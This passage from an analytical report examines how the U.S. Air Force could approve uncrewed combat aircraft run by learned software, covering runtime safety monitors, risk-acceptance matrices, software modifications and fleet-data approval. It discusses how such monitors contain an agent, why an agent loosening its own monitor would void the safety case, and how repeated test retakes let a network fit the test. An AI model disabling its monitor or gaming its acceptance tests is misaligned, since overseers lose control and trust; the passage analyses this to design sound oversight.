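The filter may find no safe command, in which case the analysis requires it to warn the pilot and send an error signal that hands over control. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same signal would have to start a verified escape maneuver, such as a turn away from the leader's last known position.

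### Three harder cases in combat

The analysis of Have Leash excludes both terrain collisions and adversaries. A combat aircraft could face both at once.

#### Evading a missile near the ground

Suppose an agent is flying at 250 m/s, 400 m above the ground, and enters a 30-degree dive to escape a missile. By the earlier calculation, the backup needs 338 m to recover, so the monitor lets the agent dive for only about half a second before the backup takes over and pulls up. The aircraft avoids the ground but flies a predictable path in front of the missile.

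Imagine that the missile has a 60% chance of hitting an aircraft that pulls up and a 30% chance of hitting one that keeps diving, but that the longer dive carries a 20% risk of hitting the ground. The total chance of losing the aircraft in the longer dive is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

The monitor has worked as designed and made the loss of the aircraft more likely. All six premises can still hold, because the missile isn't one of the hazards in the argument. Adding the missile as a limit wouldn't necessarily help, since there may be no path that avoids both it and the ground.

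A commander could reasonably want a wartime setting with smaller buffers, like the low-flying mode that F-16 pilots can select. The authority would also have to assess that setting, and an official would have to accept the added risk. The agent should not be able to select it, because if unverified software can loosen its own monitor, the airworthiness case can no longer rely on the monitor to limit what that software does.

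#### Battle damage

A monitor normally predicts the recovery of an undamaged aircraft. If damage reduces the available pull-up from 5 g to 3 g, the height needed in the same 30-degree dive rises from 338 m to about 552 m, including the one-second delay. A monitor that doesn't account for the damage will start the recovery more than 200 m too low. A hard pull might also break a weakened wing.

A monitor could detect some damage by comparing the load factor it commands with the one it measures. If the two clearly differed, it could raise the minimum altitude, limit the aircraft to gentle turns and send it home. But setting the new limits would require a model of the damaged aircraft, and engineers can't test every pattern of damage in advance.

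Airworthiness approval applies to a stated configuration, and a hole in the wing takes an aircraft outside it, whether or not the aircraft has a crew. A pilot can feel that something is wrong and improvise. For an uncrewed aircraft, the most defensible approach is probably to verify recoveries for a few broad levels of lost performance and limit the airworthiness claim to those levels.

#### Losing position data at a geofence

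Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation while an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s towards a geofence 2,350 m away. If the aircraft holds its present path, which is one of the contingency options for Have Leash, it will cross the boundary in under 12 seconds. It has to turn immediately, while it still has a good estimate of its position.

After that, the aircraft can navigate with its inertial unit, which calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations. A good unit drifts by roughly one nautical mile an hour, or about 0.5 m/s. The monitor could therefore move the geofence inwards by 300 m after ten minutes and by about 1,850 m after an hour. The position is no longer exact, but its error has a known limit, so the argument still works. With only airspeed, heading and an unknown wind of up to 20 m/s, the error could reach 12 km in ten minutes, so the aircraft would need to leave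 the area at once.

False satellite signals are worse than missing ones because they can go undetected. Many navigation systems use satellite data to correct the drift of the inertial unit. If an enemy shifts the false position slowly enough, the system keeps correcting the inertial unit to match, so comparing the two reveals no error. A separate inertial unit that never receives satellite corrections would give the monitor an independent check, but it would add equipment, and the monitor would have to allow for the unit's drift.

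### Mission errors that no flight monitor catches

An agent can attack the wrong aircraft while keeping its altitude, speed, load factor and distance from other traffic within limits, in which case the monitor does not intervene.

The analysis of Have Leash separates this type of error from flight hazards. Four of its six hazards could injure people or damage the aircraft: flying too close to something, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace and manoeuvring too violently. The other two, losing the test data and failing to carry out the planned operation, threaten only the mission. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues require the wingman to refuse a wrong rejoin point from the leader if flying there would be unsafe. The wingman would still accept a wrong point that was safe to fly to, so they ask the leader to double-check the point.

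A few limits serve both purposes. A geofence protects people and other aircraft outside the test range, and Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues also note that entering prohibited airspace during an operation could look like aggression to another country. The monitor can enforce such a boundary because the limit depends only on the aircraft's position.

Target identity is harder to monitor because no sensor measures hostility directly, and the software that infers it from radar or infrared images may itself be a neural network. A verified interlock could block a weapon unless a human had authorised the attack and the target's measured position was inside an approved area. This would stop an agent from firing without permission, but not from firing at a friendly aircraft that a human operator had mistaken for an enemy.

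## Accepting risk for combat aircraft without a crew

Even a good assurance case for a monitor can leave a criterion only partly satisfied, as Rowanhill and colleagues found with 14.3.3. The Air Force can still let the aircraft fly if an official of the right rank accepts the remaining risk. Much of that risk falls on the crew in a crewed fighter, but without a crew it falls on the aircraft and anyone below or beside it.

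### How the Air Force rates a risk

The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) describes how to rate the hazard from an unmet criterion. Engineers list the accidents that could follow and rate each one for severity and probability, before and after mitigations such as a redesign or a flight restriction. The technical airworthiness authority, or a delegate, must approve the ratings before anyone accepts the risk.

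An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. The financial threshold for a marginal accident is $100,000, and anything less is negligible. Engineers combine severity with probability to get a code from 1 to 20, where 1 is the worst.

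| Probability per flying hour or per sortie | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 1,000 | 1 High | 3 High | 7 Serious | 13 Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 High | 5 High | 9 Serious | 16 Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4 High | 6 Serious | 11 Medium | 18 Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 8 Serious | 10 Medium | 14 Medium | 19 Low |
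| Improbable: below 1 in 1 million | 12 Medium | 15 Medium | 17 Medium | 20 Low |

The level of risk determines who signs to accept it. An earlier edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), names the same officials as Mueller's chart: the acquisition executive for high risks, the programme executive officer for serious ones and the programme manager for medium ones. The 2020 edition also requires the programme to consult the Air Force Safety Center and the command that will fly the aircraft about any serious or high risk. High risks also go to the service's chief of safety.

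### A crash on a range and a crash on a town

Suppose a fault makes an uncrewed jet crash twice in every 100,000 flying hours, on average. The Air Force wants its new uncrewed fighters to cost no more than $20 million each before sensors and weapons, according to Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026). At that price, losing one counts as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. The probability of a crash counts as occasional, and the two ratings together give a risk code of 4, which is high.

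Now suppose the aircraft spends a tenth of its time over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, and that a crash would kill everyone in an area of 1,500 square metres. Each crash in the town would then kill about three people.

| | 200-hour test over an empty range | 200-hour test, a tenth of it over a town | Fleet flying 100,000 hours a year, a tenth of it over towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk code | 4 High | 4 High | 4 High |
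| Expected aircraft losses | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2 a year |
| Expected crashes in a town | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.2 a year |
| Expected deaths on the ground | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.6 a year |

The matrix doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a $20 million loss and three deaths fall in the same column. It also doesn't account for how much the aircraft will fly. The difference appears in a separate part of the assessment, projected losses, where engineers multiply the accident rate by planned flying hours and the cost of each accident. They must include losses to people outside the programme.

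This rule may have a gap, because when one hazard could lead to several accidents, the programme only has to calculate projected losses for the one with the highest risk. If engineers listed "crash in a town" separately, its probability would be two per million flying hours, which gives code 8. The loss of the aircraft has code 4, a higher risk, so the programme could arguably report the expected aircraft losses and leave out the expected deaths. An official asked to accept the risk should insist on seeing both.

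Because of the $10 million threshold, rerouting the aircraft around the town would leave the code at 4 even though it would remove the expected deaths. A $9 million aircraft with the same chance of crashing would have a code of 6 over the empty range, a serious risk that a less senior official could accept.

#### Flying hours or sorties

The programme can also choose to measure probability per flying hour or per sortie. The Air Force encourages programmes with crewed aircraft to use sorties, which is more cautious because crewed sorties last more than an hour on average. It lets programmes use flying hours for uncrewed aircraft that fly for many hours at a time.

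An uncrewed fighter may fly much shorter sorties than a surveillance drone. If it crashes six times per million flying hours, its risk is serious. If its sorties last two hours, that same rate is twelve crashes per million sorties, and the risk is high. The unit used would then determine whether the programme executive officer could accept the risk or would have to send it to the acquisition executive.

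Either figure would be hard to prove for a new aircraft. By the 3/T rule, showing a rate below one per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure. Where engineers can't calculate a probability, they may use a verbal scale, on which "remote" means unlikely but possible in the life of one aircraft. Engineers can reasonably make that judgement about a familiar kind of battery or valve, but they would have very little to base it on for a learned controller with no monitor.

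### What changes when nobody is on board

Removing the crew removes the most obvious victims of a crash. Engineers can leave out the criteria for ejection seats and oxygen.

An uncrewed aircraft can also be sacrificed. If everything else fails over an empty range, an operator or an automatic system can shut down the engine and let the aircraft crash, though this isn't an acceptable recovery over a town. The range must also be large enough. An aircraft flying level at 250 m/s and 6,000 m would take about 35 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance, and would travel about 8.7 km in that time. If the command took another ten seconds to take effect, the aircraft would need to be more than 11 km from the edge of the range. The system must also prevent the aircraft from gliding, which could carry it much further.

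The aircraft also has no safety pilot like the X-62A's, who can complete a recovery, look for traffic and land. A remote operator may not be able to do these things either. The U.S. Air Force's briefing slides on its new uncrewed fighters, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, contrast direct control of older drones with "intent-based commands and monitoring". Tyler Gavin, an engineer at the manufacturer Anduril, said the company deliberately avoided putting a stick and throttle in a box on the ground, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness*. An operator could order such an aircraft to return but probably couldn't fly it out of a spin by hand.

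The people still at risk include residents under the flight path, the mechanics who launch the aircraft and the crews of other aircraft nearby. If an uncrewed wingman has a five-in-a-million chance per hour of hitting the fighter it accompanies, a pilot who flies with one wingman for 100 hours a year over five years has a 0.25% chance of a collision. With four wingmen, each with the same independent risk, the chance is about 1%. As more uncrewed aircraft join each formation, each one must therefore be safer to keep the pilot's risk the same.

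### When the standard assessment is not practical

The U.S. Air Force's *Non-Standard Airworthiness Assessment* (2023) allows a shorter procedure for some aircraft in place of the standard criterion-by-criterion compliance check. The technical airworthiness authority must first decide that the standard procedure can't reasonably be done and that there is a compelling military need to operate the aircraft. The shorter procedure can apply to experiments that involve limited testing or are not expected to lead to a fielded aircraft, contractor-owned aircraft with no existing technical data, and the first fielding of an urgently needed capability.

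Independent assessors approved by the authority each review a technical area that corresponds to a subsection of MIL-HDBK-516. New technologies can become extra areas. The assessors study the available data, decide whether the planned flights create a hazard in their area, explain why and recommend restrictions. Officials then accept the remaining risk, and the authority issues a special flight release.

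A non-standard assessment would suit a short experiment with a learned controller. In the standard process, engineers have to report that the network falls short of criteria such as 15.2.3. A non-standard assessor could ask the simpler question of what the network might do to people or property during 20 hours over a particular range. The answer might depend mostly on the monitor and the size of the range.

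The disadvantage of the shorter assessment is that reviewers may forget things that a detailed list of criteria would help them notice. The Air Force acknowledges that the shorter assessment may result in higher risks. It also says it is "essential" that programmes expecting to field an aircraft account for the expected criteria in the design. Otherwise, a programme that uses the shorter assessment to fly early may need an expensive redesign later.

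### What "tailored airworthiness" means

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the most important test of how much risk the Air Force will accept. CCA are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take on some of the danger. The first two are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury.

The Air Force's briefing slides list "Tailored Airworthiness" and "Risk tolerant flight test" among the ways the programme gains speed, but define neither. Tailoring is a normal part of airworthiness, since every certification basis includes only the criteria that apply to the design. "Tailored Airworthiness" could mean any of three things, with very different implications for safety. The authority might only be omitting criteria that don't apply, such as those for ejection seats, or it might be accepting less evidence than usual for criteria that do apply,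 or using the non-standard assessment.

Before live weapons tests, the programme flew inert weapons on the aircraft to check structural strength and handling. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* said this followed the "same detailed approach" as every other aircraft test programme. So whatever tailoring means, it probably doesn't mean a general exemption from airworthiness testing.

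Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter acquisition, came closest to explaining risk-tolerant testing when he described accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He means that the programme would rather lose an aircraft in testing than send a less mature one into combat, or send it too late. The slides state the priority more bluntly: "Schedule is sacred". They also say to expect concurrency, which means building production aircraft during testing.

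### First flights and a crash

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril emphasised its YFQ-44A was semi-autonomous from the first flight. A semi-autonomous aircraft does not necessarily use learned software, since conventional software can take off, follow a route and land without a pilot.

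In February 2026, the programme began testing mission autonomy, the separate software that decides how to carry out a task. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* names Collins as the supplier for the YFQ-42 and Shield AI for the YFQ-44. Aerospace America describes a flight in which Fury's basic flight software flew it to dedicated test airspace, where Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, took over. Hivemind flew a series of planned tests, which Anduril's own mission software then repeated. Using unproven software only inside test airspace is a sensible way to keep it away from third parties.

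Shield AI had supplied a learned agent for the X-62A, but the accounts of the CCA flights do not establish that Hivemind used one on them. A mission autonomy program can combine neural networks with ordinary rules and route planning. Reporters call this software an "AI pilot", but an airworthiness engineer can infer very little from that label about how to assess it.

#### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, causing the crash. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, technical authorities endorsed changes to the software, and the company announced the return to flight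 on 21 May.

The company did not explain how the miscalculation caused the crash, but an error in either weight or centre of gravity could be dangerous. An aircraft's stalling speed is proportional to the square root of its weight. If an autopilot calculates a stalling speed of 130 knots, but the aircraft is 20% heavier than the weight used in the calculation, it will stall at 130 × √1.2, or about 142 knots. A climb at 140 knots would be safe by the autopilot's calculation but would stall the aircraft. If the centre of gravity is further back than the position the autopilot uses, the nose moves more than expected for the same control movement.

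The fault was in the autopilot, not the mission software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which handles the basics of flying. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes it as a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. None of these sources states whether it included any learned component. A miscalculated weight sounds more like an error in conventional software, but that is only an inference.

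A monitor around the mission software would not have prevented this crash, because it would have handed control to the same flight autonomy. The monitor might also have used the same wrong weight to predict a recovery. Even with correct figures, an aircraft has little height in which to recover just after takeoff. Approving an uncrewed fighter therefore depends at least as much on ordinary, well-tested flight software as on containing the AI.

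The crash also shows how crude a probability rating is for a new aircraft. The YFQ-42A prototypes had been flying for less than eight months, and they would have needed more than 1,000 flying hours for one loss to fall below the "frequent" threshold. On the accident record alone, the code could easily have been 1. The programme could reasonably argue for a better rating after it fixed the fault, but only on the basis of engineering analysis.

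### Production, crewed fighters and missiles

On 17 June 2026, less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight, the Air Force ordered both designs into production. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the decision came four months early. The service expects to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command's EOU Featured Multiple Daily Sorties* reports that both types also moved into a further phase of development. They would normally still need flight releases for that testing, because a production contract is not an airworthiness approval.

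The tests have brought more people close to the aircraft. In April, ordinary airmen rather than engineers or test pilots operated a YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base. It flew there from a company site in southern California and back, according to Defense Daily's *Air Combat Command's EOU Tests Anduril's YFQ-44A*. An assessment limited to flights over the Edwards ranges would have missed the risk on those journeys. By September the type had flown alongside F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

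In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The two aircraft took off from Edwards and met in the air, and the pilot sent the YFQ-44A an updated mission plan by data link. According to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026), the YFQ-44A's own software worked out the manoeuvres. Libertad Digital adds that the demonstration lasted several hours and that F-22 pilots had tried something similar in February with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. Neither account says whether the software was developed with machine learning or, more important for the F-22 pilot's safety, how close the aircraft flew or what would have separated them if the software had failed.

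A YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Until a released weapon is safely clear of the aircraft, the Air Force rates the probability of an accident per release, not per flying hour. So a 1-in-10,000 chance per release that the missile strikes the aircraft would be a high risk, even if the aircraft fired only one missile in 1,000 flying hours.

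Other countries are flying similar aircraft, but public accounts contain less detail about how they accept the risk. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has flown more than 150 test sorties in Australia and the United States, and Boeing and Rheinmetall are offering a new version to Germany, according to Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*. The number of sorties does not show which official accepted the risk or on what evidence, and without those details it would be unfair to call the Australian approach stricter or looser than the American one.

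### How much more risk is reasonable

The simplest argument for accepting more risk is that the aircraft are cheap. Indian Defense News' *US Air Force Accelerates Production of Semi-Autonomous Combat Aircraft Fleet* (2026) cites early estimates that each will cost about a third as much as an F-35. If one crashes in an empty desert, the programme loses money and some time. For a $20 million aircraft, reducing the chance of that loss over a test programme from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would save $180,000 on average, which alone would not justify spending millions on more analysis.

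This argument is much weaker for a fleet. If 500 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, the fleet flies 100,000 hours. A crash rate of one per 1,000 hours, perhaps tolerable for a few prototypes, would destroy 100 aircraft a year at a cost of $2 billion. An official who accepts a risk for testing should therefore not accept it for service at the same time. The Air Force requires each risk acceptance to have a stated duration, and a request for one that covers the aircraft's whole life must include a plan to review it periodically.

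Supporters also argue that if CCA arrive late, crewed fighters may have to fly the most dangerous missions instead, and some of their pilots may die. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the aircraft working when they arrive, and rushing makes that less likely. It also justifies more risk in wartime than in peacetime, when the people under the flight path gain nothing immediate from early delivery.

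Helfrich argues that the programme learns by flying. After the April crash, he said that the response "validates our approach" and that the programme had identified a risk and learned from the data. It is better to find an autopilot fault with one uncrewed prototype than with a squadron flying beside crewed fighters. However, a crash is a good way to learn only if cheaper methods couldn't have found the fault. Engineers can weigh an aircraft on the ground and simulate take-offs with wrong values for its weight, so finding the April fault may not have been worth the loss of an aircraft. Helfrich's reasoning is also hard to test, because if a programme treats both a crash and an uneventful year as support for its approach, neither is much evidence for it.

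#### Who bears the risk and who accepts it

The strongest reason for caution is that someone other than the people most exposed accepts the risk. The assessment must summarise the views of the Safety Center, the units that will fly the aircraft and other organisations whose personnel might be hurt. Those units can speak for the F-22 pilot, but the residents of a desert town have no equivalent representative. Engineers must, however, count harm to "uninvolved parties" when they rate severity.

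Accidents could also make pilots distrust the aircraft. After a collision or a near miss, they might keep their uncrewed wingmen too far away to fight alongside them. A programme that saved six months by testing less could lose much more time regaining pilots' trust.

The executives who accept serious and high risks are also under pressure, because they are responsible for delivering aircraft on time and must weigh a certain, visible delay against an accident that is only possible. The technical authority has to approve the ratings, so an executive can't simply relabel a high risk as a serious one. But for a catastrophic accident, the risk is high at an estimated 11 crashes per million hours and serious at 9. Nobody can estimate the crash rate of new software that precisely, so a small, defensible change in an assumption could determine which executive accepts the risk.

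A programme could reduce this pressure by accepting risk separately for each area where the aircraft flies. Its executive could accept a fairly high chance of losing an aircraft over an empty range, as long as the system that keeps it there is well verified. Flights over inhabited land would need a separate acceptance based on expected deaths, with the unproven mission software switched off. Flights near crewed fighters would need another, with a minimum distance that increases if the uncrewed aircraft's position data become less accurate. The programme could then keep up a fast pace of flights over the range without exposing F-22 pilots or people in towns to the same risk.

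## Approving software that changes after fielding

An airworthiness approval covers the software that engineers assessed, but the Air Force wants the software on its CCA to change often. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the unit working out how to use the aircraft. In a panel discussion reported in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), he said he wants to fly, criticise the result, send corrections to the developer and have an improved version the next day. The X-62A team changed agents within hours, but it had only one aircraft to watch, with a safety pilot on board.

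### How the Air Force handles a modification

Any change to an approved aircraft's hardware, software, technical data or use, even a temporary one, is a modification. The chief engineer first decides whether the modification is related to airworthiness. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024), a modification is airworthiness-related if engineers would have to verify compliance with any criterion in MIL-HDBK-516, apart from those on systems engineering and system safety. Rowanhill and colleagues thought a neural network would struggle to meet two of the handbook's criteria, 14.3.3 and 15.2.3. Criterion 14.3.3 is in the system safety section, so it can't make a modification airworthiness-related, but 15.2.3 can.

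If the modification is unrelated to airworthiness, the programme records a description, a statement that it is unrelated and an approving signature, and the process ends. Otherwise, the chief engineer determines whether it is reportable. Engineers list the credible hazards and rate the risk of each before mitigation, giving no credit for tests not yet done. The modification is reportable if the worst risk is serious or high. Engineers with delegated authority may treat a lower-risk modification as reportable, for example because they lack qualified staff, but they may not treat a reportable modification as non-reportable.

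In Mueller's decision tree, the technical airworthiness authority approves the certification basis, compliance report and release for a reportable modification. A director of engineering or chief engineer with delegated authority approves them for a non-reportable one. In both cases, another official accepts the remaining risk.

New software that flies a $20 million aircraft would usually be reportable. A hazard that could destroy the aircraft is at least a serious risk unless its probability is below one in a million per flying hour, and nobody could show that for an untested network. However, engineers may count compliance data that a recognised authority has already approved, such as, in the U.S. Air Force's example, environmental tests on a part approved for another aircraft type. A programme could argue that the evidence for an approved monitor also counts, and rate the risk of new weights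 on the assumption that the monitor works. The bulletin doesn't address that argument.

The chief engineer goes through the handbook subsection by subsection to find the criteria that a software change affects. Engineers then verify those criteria, and earlier findings stand for the rest. There is no standard list of tests to repeat. The US Air Force can record the result in a supplemental approval, which relies on the original approval for everything the modification doesn't affect and can't remain in effect longer than the original.

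The Air Force Test Center has a faster procedure for non-reportable test modifications. Its chief engineers can decide that a modified aircraft may fly under its existing release. In September 2025, a Department of the Air Force memorandum, valid for at most a year, also let them issue new releases, but only for modifications that complied with MIL-HDBK-516C. If a modification failed to comply with one or more sections, the draft release went to the centre's director of engineering. Releases for learned software that supports a safety-critical function would probably have gone to the director, because the U.S. Air Force says such software typically doesn't meet all the verification expectations in section 15.

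### Why retraining does not fit

This process works well when engineers can tell what a change affects. Suppose programmers lower the g limit for carrying heavy bombs from 5 g to 4.5 g. The code for that limit runs only when the aircraft carries heavy bombs, so a reviewer can show that the change doesn't affect flights without them.

The toy altitude network from the discussion of DO-178C behaves differently. For an aircraft x hundred feet too low, its command was

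pitch = −5 max(0, x) + 10 max(0, x − 1)

Suppose retraining changes the −5 to +1 and nothing else. When the aircraft is 100 feet too low, the command goes from 5 degrees nose down to 1 degree nose up, which fixes the fault. But at 300 feet too low, the old network passed its test by commanding 5 degrees nose up, and the new one commands 23 degrees, which could stall the aircraft if it is flying slowly.

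In a full-sized network, retraining typically changes nearly all the weights, so engineers can't identify any part of its behaviour that the update didn't affect. A very small change to the weights usually makes only a small difference to any one command. But a controller may issue 50 commands a second, and each affects the state from which it calculates the next, so two versions of the controller can end up flying quite different paths.

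Daily updates would also restart the count of failure-free hours every day. If 500 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would log about 274 hours on each version, enough to show only that it crashes less often than about once every 91 hours.

The Department of the Air Force said in April 2024 that a streamlined process had improved software update timelines for the T-7A, a training aircraft, by 77%. It gave no starting figure, but an improvement of that size would shorten a six-month update to about six weeks. That is a useful gain for conventional software, but still far from Jensen's aim of an update the next day.

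### Separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy

The Air Force's main approach is to confine frequent changes to software it regards as less critical. In Cantwell's account, Colonel Helfrich describes the flight autonomy, but not the mission autonomy, as safety-critical. If the two are separate, developers can update or replace the mission software without changing the flight controls.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, connects mission software to an aircraft's flight autonomy. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains that A-GRA standardises interfaces and reference code, and that a consortium including the Air Force developed it. Mission software companies write their programs with a shared development kit, and the aircraft manufacturer then integrates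 them with its own flight autonomy.

In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had integrated the architecture on both CCA designs, each with a different company's mission software. The Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) presents this as evidence that mission software can be separated from particular aircraft. At that point, however, each company's software was paired with only one design, and Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reports that Shield AI's software had not yet flown on Anduril's aircraft. The integrations show that the architecture can work on two aircraft, but not that the companies' software is interchangeable.

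The later YFQ-44A flight, on which Shield AI's software and then Anduril's own flew the same tests, is better evidence that one airframe can fly with either company's software. For airworthiness, engineers would also need to know what happens when a program goes wrong. Even with a standard message format, a mission program could slow a shared computer or send a correctly formatted command that is dangerous in the circumstances.

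The separation would help most if the Air Force could classify each mission update as unrelated to airworthiness. The paperwork would then be a description, a statement and a signature, which a programme could plausibly complete overnight. But that classification would be justified only if the mission software can't affect safety.

#### Whether mission software can endanger the aircraft

The US Air Force defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure would directly cause a catastrophic or critical accident. Mission software can fall outside this definition if the flight autonomy reliably rejects dangerous commands. But the Air Force also examines everything each safety-critical function needs to work, so mission software is part of a safety-critical function if it alone keeps two aircraft apart.

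Mission software probably does some work that affects airworthiness already. Jensen said his unit treats mission autonomy like a student pilot, who learns basic behaviour such as holding position and avoiding traffic before tactics. The panel said pilots must be able to trust the aircraft to stay in their assigned airspace and keep their distance. A mission program that chooses routes does much the same job as a flight management system, which Britain's MAA counts among the systems likely to affect airworthiness.

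Mission software can also cause trouble through commands that are each safe on their own. A program that constantly flies at the monitor's limit gives the recovery more chances to fail. A program might also use too much fuel. Suppose an aircraft burns 1.5 kg of fuel per kilometre and is 400 km from its base. It needs 600 kg to get home, plus perhaps 150 kg in reserve. If the program continues its mission until only 700 kg is left, it has used part of the reserve, even though it may not have broken any limit on altitude, speed or load.

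When several aircraft fly together, a monitor that correctly protects one aircraft can endanger another. Suppose mission software sends one aircraft down a valley and another along the same route 100 m above it. If the lower aircraft's ground-collision monitor commands a pull-up, that aircraft could climb into the upper one. The number of pairs to keep apart also grows quickly, from 6 among 4 aircraft to 66 among 12.

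Supporters of the separation can reply that engineers should move these protections into the flight autonomy. It could calculate the fuel needed to get home and turn the aircraft back when the margin runs out. It could also keep aircraft apart. The simulation in which 15 F-16s crossed a circle suggests that monitored software could do this even if the controllers were unreliable. The flight autonomy could limit repeated interventions by taking the aircraft home after the third one. If a recovery fails once in 100,000 attempts, recoveries could then fail on no more than about three in 100,000 flights, whatever the mission software did. The recovery would have to be about 30 times more reliable to bring that rate below one in a million.

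These replies are good, but they make the flight autonomy larger and harder to verify. A fuel limit also depends on information that usually belongs to mission planning, such as wind and possible runway closures. In the example, a 50 m/s headwind at an airspeed of 200 m/s raises the fuel needed from 600 to 800 kg. Each protection that moves into the flight autonomy also becomes harder to update. Designing mission software so that it isn't safety-critical is therefore reasonable, but each aircraft's programme office would still have to show that its design achieves this.

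### Approving a range of changes in advance

Another proposal is to approve a type of change once, together with the tests that each change of that type must pass. US law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, under which the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

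Civil aviation has a more limited version. Under DO-178C, a developer can designate part of an aircraft's software as user-modifiable. An operator such as an airline can then change that part within agreed constraints without going back to the regulator. The developer must protect the rest of the software from such changes.

A plan for a fighter's mission software might allow new neural network weights as long as the network's size, inputs, outputs and operational design domain stayed the same. A change to any of these, or to the monitor, would fall outside the plan and need a normal review. Each new version would have to pass the same timing tests and mathematical proofs, then complete 3,000 simulated landing approaches without a failure. Computers can repeat all of these checks overnight.

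Automatic tests create a problem if developers can retake them. Suppose the 3,000 approaches are meant to exclude any network that fails more than once in 1,000. A network that fails once in 500 has a chance of about 0.25% of passing:

0.998<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.0025

If a team submits 100 versions that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. A team that submits one version a week would reach 100 in less than two years. The authority could require the team to record every attempt, and could lengthen the test after each failure. It should also generate new situations each time. Otherwise, developers may gradually adapt the network to the test, even if they don't mean to.

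The US Air Force's present rules only partly allow for such a plan. One approval can cover several configurations, but the supporting assessments must include them all and a document must identify each one. Engineers can't list weights that don't exist yet, so the authority would have to accept a description of which files qualify. The authority may approve changes to its own process, and the Air Force asks programmes to describe planned deviations in the airworthiness plan, so a programme could propose the arrangement there.

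The medical comparison also has limits, because an opponent looks for weaknesses that a fixed set of tests missed, and a patient doesn't. A plan of this kind therefore suits flying approaches and routes better than dogfighting, where it would have to rely mainly on the monitor.

### Approval that depends on fleet data

A programme could also treat approval as continuous and use data from each flight to confirm or withdraw it. The Air Force already does this to some extent. To extend a flight release, a programme must report the fleet's flying hours and every major accident since the last approval, including the causes and corrections. Programme managers must also monitor aircraft in service. If one is no longer safe, the Department of the Air Force requires them to reduce the risk immediately or revoke its certificate.

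Continuous approval would apply these checks to each software version and use more sensitive measures than accidents, most obviously monitor interventions. If the old version triggered the monitor once every ten hours, engineers would expect about ten interventions in 100 hours of the new one. If they saw 20, the new version would probably be worse, because an unchanged rate would produce 20 or more in only about one of every 300 such trials. A rise in the crash rate from one to two per 100,000 hours would take far longer to detect.

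The programme could load a new version onto ten aircraft before the rest of the fleet. If each flew two hours a day, together they would reach 100 hours in five days. This is much faster than a conventional review, but too slow for a new version every day. Loading it onto every aircraft at once would produce data sooner, but would expose the whole fleet to the same fault on the same day.

The programme could also withdraw an update quickly if each aircraft kept the previous approved version and could return to it. It should agree beforehand on what would trigger a withdrawal, such as 20 interventions in 100 hours, because commanders may be reluctant to lose a new tactic once they rely on it.

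Fleet data are still a poor substitute for evidence gathered before flight, because a low number of interventions could mean either that the software flies well or that the monitor is missing dangerous commands. Frequent updates may also reduce pilots' trust in the aircraft. The officers on Cantwell's panel said that pilots gain trust by seeing the software behave correctly many times, and an update can change behaviour the pilots had learned to expect.

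### Learning in flight

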